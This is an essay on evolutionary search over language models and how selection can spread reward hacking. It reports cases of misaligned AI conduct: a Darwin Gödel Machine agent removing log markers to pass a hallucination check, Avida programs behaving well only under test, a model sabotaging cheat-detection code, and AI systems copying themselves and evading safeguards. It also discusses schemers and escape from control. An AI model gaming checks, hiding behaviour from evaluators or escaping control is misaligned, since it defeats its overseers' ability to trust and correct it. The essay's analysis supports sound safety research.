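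Competition for questions needs no extra tests, because the scheme already has every variant's answers, but it requires storing more distinct models, in this case 15. Each method used four H100 GPUs for about 24 hours. All three searches also lost much of the original mathematical ability. Routing each task to the right specialist would have given a mean of 81.6.

### Archives

An archive keeps older or specialised variants available as parents even when they don't have the highest overall score. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024), Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues used an archive to combine three eight-billion-parameter Llama models that specialised in coding, databases and operating systems.

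CycleQD keeps three archives of models, one per skill. The coding archive, for example, is a grid that sorts models by their database and operating-system scores, with 15 levels of each. Each cell holds the model with the best coding score at that combination of levels. In each generation, CycleQD merges two models from one archive and mutates the result. The archives take turns supplying the two models. The new model enters every archive where its cell is empty or holds a weaker model. After 1,200 generations, CycleQD merges the best model from each archive into one.

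| Method | Coding | Databases | Operating systems | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist on average | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuning one model on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

CycleQD clearly beat plain averaging and fine-tuning. NSGA-II, an older evolutionary algorithm, came within 0.8 points of CycleQD. It has no archive of this kind, but it has its own rule for preserving variety. The coding test has only about 200 problems, so each coding score has a standard error of about three points, and the comparison doesn't show that either way of preserving variety is better.

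The ablations don't remove the archives, so they can't show how much the archives contribute. Complete separation did lower the score, however. When Kuroki and colleagues ran three separate searches with the same total compute and merged the winners, the mean was 47.6. Sharing new models between the archives and alternating the skills raised it to 49.4. A better mutation method and choosing stronger parents added the remaining three points.

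CycleQD took about 410 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the specialists, compared with 200 for fine-tuning. Most of the extra time went into testing agents on the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides clearer evidence for keeping lower-scoring parents. It scored about ten points lower on SWE-bench when it always built on the top scorer.

### Separate lineages

Keeping subpopulations apart makes it less likely that they all lose the same ability. If each of N parents has an ability with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between parents, then the chance that at least one has it is, in Gilestro's model,

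ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

Suppose five parents each have a 30% chance of keeping a rare ability. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one keeps it is 83%. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the chance falls to 41%, and for five identical copies it is 30%, the same as for one model. Copying a winner raises this correlation, so the rest of the population is less likely to keep an ability that the winner has lost.

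Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* that repeated merging also makes models more alike. They started with three models based on Mistral-7B and repeatedly merged the highest scorers. The best average on three benchmarks rose from 66.28 to 68.72 in two generations and then stopped rising. By then, the weight changes in most of the merged pairs had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.98.

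In a second run, Hu and colleagues also merged the best model with its least related partner in each later generation. The best score reached 69.13 by the fifth generation, 0.41 points higher than in the first run. That gain could easily come from extra attempts, because the second run made 15 merges and the first only 11, and they appear to have used the same benchmarks to choose models and to report the results. A run that merged randomly chosen models reached 68.55, only 0.17 points below the run that always merged the highest scorers.

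## When selection favours the score over the intended behaviour

A genetic algorithm copies whatever scores well, including variants that exploit the measure instead of doing the task (reward hacking). For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. The variant doesn't need to have cheating as a goal, because selection spreads any change that raises the score, including a random one that exploits a flaw in the measure.

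### How fast an exploit spreads

In the Price equation, let the trait z be 1 for a variant that exploits a flaw and 0 for any other, so that the mean of z is the exploiters' share of the population, p. With exact copying, this share changes by the selection term alone:

Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The share rises whenever exploiters leave more copies than the average variant, whether or not the designer wanted the trait.

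Suppose 1% of variants exploit a flaw, all of them rank in the top half, and copies of the top half replace the bottom half. Each exploiter then leaves two copies. Since the mean of w is 1, the covariance is 2p − p = p, where p is the exploiters' share. That share doubles each generation and reaches 64% after six. Exploiters then fill the whole top half, so the next round removes all other variants.

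Fitness-proportional selection is slower. If honest variants score 60 and exploiters score 72, a 20% advantage, the change per generation is

Δp = 0.2p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.2p)

This is only 0.2 percentage points in the first generation, but the exploiters pass half of the population after about 26. Suppose an exploiter's real work deserves a score of 40. Over those 26 generations, the population's mean score rises from 60.1 to 66.4, which looks like steady progress, but the mean quality of its work falls from 59.8 to 49.3.

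Those figures are averages, and luck matters when the exploit is rare. In a population of 100, the 1% is a single variant. Fitness-proportional selection fails to draw it in the first generation 30% of the time, and it eventually dies out by chance about two times in three, despite its advantage. Truncation selection always keeps it as long as it ranks in the top half. Truncation selection, which spreads good variants fastest, is therefore also the rule most likely to let a single exploit take over.

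A small search may never produce the exploit. If one new variant in 100 has it, a GENOME run that scores about 70 variants has an even chance of producing one. Mutation can also break an exploit. If variants with a rare exploit score 20% higher than the rest and are copied in proportion to their scores, the exploit stops spreading once more than one in six of its copies lose it.

Merging or mutation can separate a hitchhiking trait, such as the best model's long answers in the earlier example, from whatever produced the high score. But an exploit itself raises the score, so selection keeps favouring the models that inherit it.

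### Different behaviour with the same score

Suppose three coding agents each pass 90 of 100 tests. One writes correct programs. Another works out which outputs the tests expect and returns those. The third writes correct programs when there are signs of a test and careless ones otherwise. They leave the same number of copies on average, so selection doesn't favour any of them. Their shares of the population change only through chance and mutation, which will tend to produce more of whichever kind is easiest to make.

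A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes this as compression. People care about many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, safety and tone, but a score reduces them to one number, so a valid proof and an invented argument may get the same mark. Under their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, hacking gets worse when training pushes hard for high scores, because the model moves towards outputs where the score is least reliable. It can also get worse when the evaluator and the model adapt to each other.

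The survey sorts exploits by what they act on:

- Surface features that tend to earn high marks, such as length, flattery or a confident tone.
- The reasoning behind an answer, for example a guess with an invented justification.
- The judge, if the scorer is itself a model with blind spots.
- The surroundings, such as test files, logs and tools.

The ways a variant can raise its score without showing the intended behaviour depend partly on what the scheme copies. An agent with access to files may be able to edit the marking program, which isn't possible for a variant that is only a prompt for answering arithmetic questions.

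Behaviour that the score never tests can also disappear without any exploit. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves a version of this for models that predict the next word. If two situations call for the same predictions in every training text, a model that treats them as one predicts just as well. Suppose the situations are equally likely and call for completely different words in one context out of a thousand. Treating them as one then increases the average loss by only 0.001 bits per word, so pressure towards a simpler model may remove the distinction. If users later bring up that context constantly, the model can only guess between the two. Dalla Riva checked the theory on very small models trained on books in several languages, so it remains a prediction for large ones.

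It is especially hard to test whether a variant behaves differently when it is being scored, because every test scores it. New questions may expose an agent that simply returns expected outputs, but an agent that is careful only under test will pass them unless the test looks like ordinary use.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a general account of this problem in 2025, in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*. A later post by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates it. The unit of selection is a cognitive pattern, meaning something inside an AI that drives its actions. The model traces how the actions that a pattern causes during training affect whether that pattern still has influence after deployment, and predicts that patterns which help themselves survive in this way are more likely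 to be there at the end. The post describes several kinds of pattern that would do well:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long term and seek selection because it would give them the power to get it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that covers only the test cases.

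If one behaviour earns the most reward, all of these patterns produce it, and all would exploit a flaw when they could, but they may behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance. A kludge would probably do nothing so organised, because its aims were fitted to the training tasks. We therefore can't tell from a model's cheating which kind of motive it has, and the motive affects what it will do in a new situation.

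The same argument applies to a population of copied models, since an exact copy of the weights includes whatever drives the behaviour. It applies less to evolved prompts, because a person can read the part that varies.

The post also acknowledges that its model leaves out many of the concrete ways motives could arise, as well as reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of an AI's motives. It says motives will probably also keep changing during deployment, through something like human culture, once AI systems have better memory and communicate more with other copies.

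The claim that the patterns behave identically also assumes that training finds a single best behaviour, which the schemes described so far are nowhere near doing. GENOME chooses among ten variants with 200 questions, so quite different behaviours can survive for a long time, and a demanding pattern such as constant checking for signs of a test could lose to a simpler one.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects talk of motives and argues that deception in the biological sense requires a feedback loop in which the deceiver's future copies depend on its success. A deployed language model has no such stake, he writes, so it only appears to deceive. This is a reasonable objection to attributing human drives to a chatbot. It is weaker against a genetic algorithm, which creates that loop because a variant that raises its test score by deception leaves more copies. However,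 Boudry thinks animal-like drives would take millions of rounds of selection to develop, and the schemes here run for ten or a hundred.

### Cases from evolving programs

Researchers saw selection produce unwanted behaviour in small computer programs long before anyone bred language models. In Tom Ray's Tierra, built more than 30 years ago, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used those of their neighbours, and that hosts then evolved resistance. Tierra had no designer's score to exploit, so it is an example of what unsupervised competition can produce rather than of reward hacking.

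In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Avida, a system that rewards self-copying programs for logic tasks. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving faster copying, so he ran each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, as in the main environment. That helped, but programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so one that used it on half of its runs had an even chance of passing the test.

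Like the third coding agent, these programs behaved well only when tested, although they were far too simple to have motives. In another case from the same collection, GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software, "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. These cases show that selection can find such exploits, but because the collection consists of striking cases, it doesn't show how often this happens.

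The nearest case among language-model agents comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, and invented the output. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the system to reduce this, scoring agents with a check that relied on markers in the tool-use log. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the instructions forbade, so the check found no invented output even though the problem remained. The team could see this because the mutation was a readable change to a program.

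This is direct evidence that a language model writing mutations can produce an exploit and that selection on the score will favour it. But it is a single case from a side experiment that optimised the check itself, so it doesn't show how often exploits occurred in the main runs.

### A test of evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

One controlled comparison suggests that the method of search affects how often hacking occurs. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. For each question they had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color", and the reward was

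R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The reward ignores what the answer says. For the colour question, any three characters earn the maximum of zero, while "Blue" loses a point.

They compared evolution strategies with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, which can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. Qiu and colleagues measured that movement by KL divergence, which is zero if the trained model gives every word the same probability as before. The table shows averages over four runs of 1,000 iterations each, on a rescaled reward where higher is better:

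| Method | Penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, smaller noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, larger noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, and the averages for those settings exclude the runs where this happened. Evolution strategies never did this, even though they had no penalty. They reached similar rewards, so weaker optimisation alone doesn't explain the difference.

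Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons why evolution strategies might resist this kind of hacking better than GRPO. First, GRPO picks words at random during training, so it can happen on a single symbol that scores well and then reinforce it, whereas evolution strategies score each altered model on its most probable answers. Second, evolution strategies depend on the scores of many altered copies. Suppose a hacked model scores 1.0 but its randomly altered copies average 0.5, while an honest model scores 0.9 and its copies average 0.88. Evolution strategies would favour the honest model. A genetic algorithm that copies the top scorer exactly would take the hacked one, so it would lack this protection even if the explanation is right.

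The result may not extend to other exploits either. Flattery or padding could easily survive small random changes to the weights, and then the average would favour them too. The test covers one model and one task with an unusually crude reward. Eight runs without hacking are compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 30%. The comparison uses KL divergence as a stand-in for preserved ability, so it doesn't show how many of the short answers were correct.

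### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In the examples so far, the damage is confined to the task with the flawed score. Wang, Tian and colleagues review recent evidence that it can spread further. Models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts have also hidden their intentions or pretended to share their developers' aims, and some of this behaviour survived later safety training. The researchers attribute this to the model learning a general habit of treating the evaluator as separate from the task, so that it can exploit evaluators elsewhere.

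Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learnt to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and in some it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This supports the behavioural selection model's main point, that the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour later.

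All of this comes from gradient training, which changes weights that many behaviours share. Copying a model doesn't change its weights, so a copy of a variant that cheats on the test is exactly as likely to misbehave elsewhere as the original. Selection could still make the wider misbehaviour more common if variants that cheat on the test also tend to misbehave in other ways. The concern is more direct for population-based training, which combines gradient training with copying. A variant that learnt to fool the verifier early would score higher, and weaker variants would then receive its weights, along with any other behaviour it had learnt.

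### Whether cheating counts as success

A score also depends on how its designers count the cheating they detect. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR said that neither figure was robust.

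No population was involved, but the choice of rule could change which model truncation selection copies. A rival model with an honest horizon of 20 hours would beat Sol under one rule and lose to it by a factor of more than 13 under the other. Leaving out the tasks with cheating can also bias the comparison, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't otherwise do.

### Checks, and what happens when selection uses them

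An imperfect check can stop a known exploit. In the earlier example, exploiters earn 40 points honestly and 32 by cheating. If a check turns cheated answers into failures, catching 37.5% of them lowers the exploiters' score from 72 to 60, the same as the honest variants. Above that rate, selection works against the exploiters.

But a check used in this way becomes part of the fitness, so selection also favours variants that evade it. Suppose one exploiter in 100 cheats in a way that the check misses. That variant is 0.01% of the population, but it still scores 72. If it always ranks in the top half, truncation selection brings it past half of the population in 13 generations, compared with six without the check. The check also reduces the chance that a working exploit appears at all, which matters more in a small scheme. A run of 70 random variants would have a 0.7% chance of producing this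 one. A language model that writes mutations and has information about how the check works could find it much sooner.

Held-out questions don't help if the same program marks them, because the exploit works there too. A useful check marks answers in a different way and plays no part in choosing parents. If scores rise but results on the check don't, the population may have found an exploit. But if the designer responds by starting again until a run passes, the check becomes another form of selection. Suppose half of all runs end with an exploit and the check catches 80% of those. About 17% of the runs that pass will still have an exploit. If 90% of all runs end with an exploit, 64% of those that pass will have one.

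Changing the tests between generations works against exploits that depend on one test. Suppose an exploit gives variants a 20% advantage on one of four tests, but those variants do 10% worse than the rest of the population on the other three. After one generation of fitness-proportional selection on each test, their numbers relative to the rest fall by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.87. Dalla Riva finds that a second set of training tasks can also restore distinctions that the original texts barely supported. Neither result applies to a flaw that all the tests share, and the Avida programs evolved a way around even randomly drawn inputs.

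The way a scheme combines several criteria also affects which variants it selects. A variant that scores 100, 45 and 45 on three criteria beats one that scores 60 on each if the scheme adds the scores, but loses if the scheme compares only their lowest scores. Comparing the lowest scores makes it much harder for a variant to profit from a flaw in a single criterion. Rules that protect variety can make this easier. M2N2's competition for questions, for example, rewards a variant for points that no other variant gets, whether they come from a rare skill or a rare exploit.

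Human reviewers can catch exploits that no program was written to find, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's team did. They do best when the change is a readable prompt or piece of code. When the change is to a model's weights, they have to judge samples of its behaviour. If a variant misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, a reviewer who reads 300 answers has only a 26% chance of seeing it happen. People also have preferences that variants can exploit. Several of the surface features in the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, including flattery and a confident tone, became common because human raters tended to approve of them.

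Checks are still useful even though every check becomes part of the fitness. A broad set of them can leave honest work as the easiest way to get a high score. How long that lasts depends on how many variants the scheme tries and how easily one of them can find a gap in the checks.

### Who decides what gets copied

In all the language-model schemes above, developers choose the score and run the copying. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 PNAS article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls this a breeder scenario and contrasts it with an ecosystem scenario, where selection arises from an open environment and the variants that persist are those that get themselves copied. Evolved prompts and merged models belong to the breeder scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls such methods domesticated evolution because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction.

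The dispute goes back to a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He argued that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three. He expected advanced AI to become selfish and seek dominance, because natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour and the conditions that make animals cooperate are unlikely to hold between people and far more capable machines.

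In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny the conclusion. They argue that the conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them while being only slightly Darwinian. AI developers look ahead, redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas across lineages, which makes their work less like blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison, because breeders also let only some animals reproduce but can choose the docile ones. Competition between companies need not change this if customers and regulators punish dangerous products, and they cite aviation and nuclear energy as parallels. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

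Müller and his co-authors think that breeding itself can go wrong. Their main reason, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers selected for traits such as yield, which don't affect whether they can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make a system better at deceiving people and escaping control. In terms of the Price equation, this is a claim about the covariance between benchmark score and controllability. If variants with higher scores tend to be harder to control, selecting on the benchmark makes the population harder to control, even though nobody wants that. If higher scores go with greater docility, or are unrelated to it, Boudry and Friederich's comparison holds up better. Both sides argue by analogy, and researchers could test their arguments by measuring this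 covariance in an actual population of models.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Rare failures are easy to miss, since a developer needs about 30,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a breeder who overlooks a rare fault in a dog risks much less than a developer who overlooks one in a system used by millions of people.

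The cases of reward hacking also show that domestication doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers had complete control over which agents reproduced, yet a variant still got a perfect score without fixing the fault. Control over copying lets people stop a run or delete a lineage once they notice a problem, but it doesn't make the score measure what they care about.

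Many real situations fall between breeding and open competition. Developers choose models by benchmarks, customers choose among products, and users of openly released weights copy and merge the ones they like. According to The Brighter Side of News, *Evolvable AI* treats this decentralised copying as one route to an ecosystem, but considers breeding less likely to end in catastrophe. The same account says that known agents can't yet replicate fully and that people still maintain the systems they run on. By July, the reply to Boudry cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

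The PNAS article warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. It therefore calls for absolute human control. Imperfect control can still hold for a long time, but it can fail quickly once a variant appears that evades it often enough. If each rogue agent attempts ten copies and safeguards stop 95% of them, each agent leaves 0.5 copies on average and the line dies out. A variant that gets past the safeguards 15% of the time leaves 1.5 copies on average, so its numbers grow.

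Boudry doubts that this is close, but he too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In practice, regulators would need a way to recognise when a system is approaching the point where copying sustains itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds, and propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for the whole system around a model. An obvious quantity to include would be the average number of surviving copies that each agent makes without permission, which should stay well below one.
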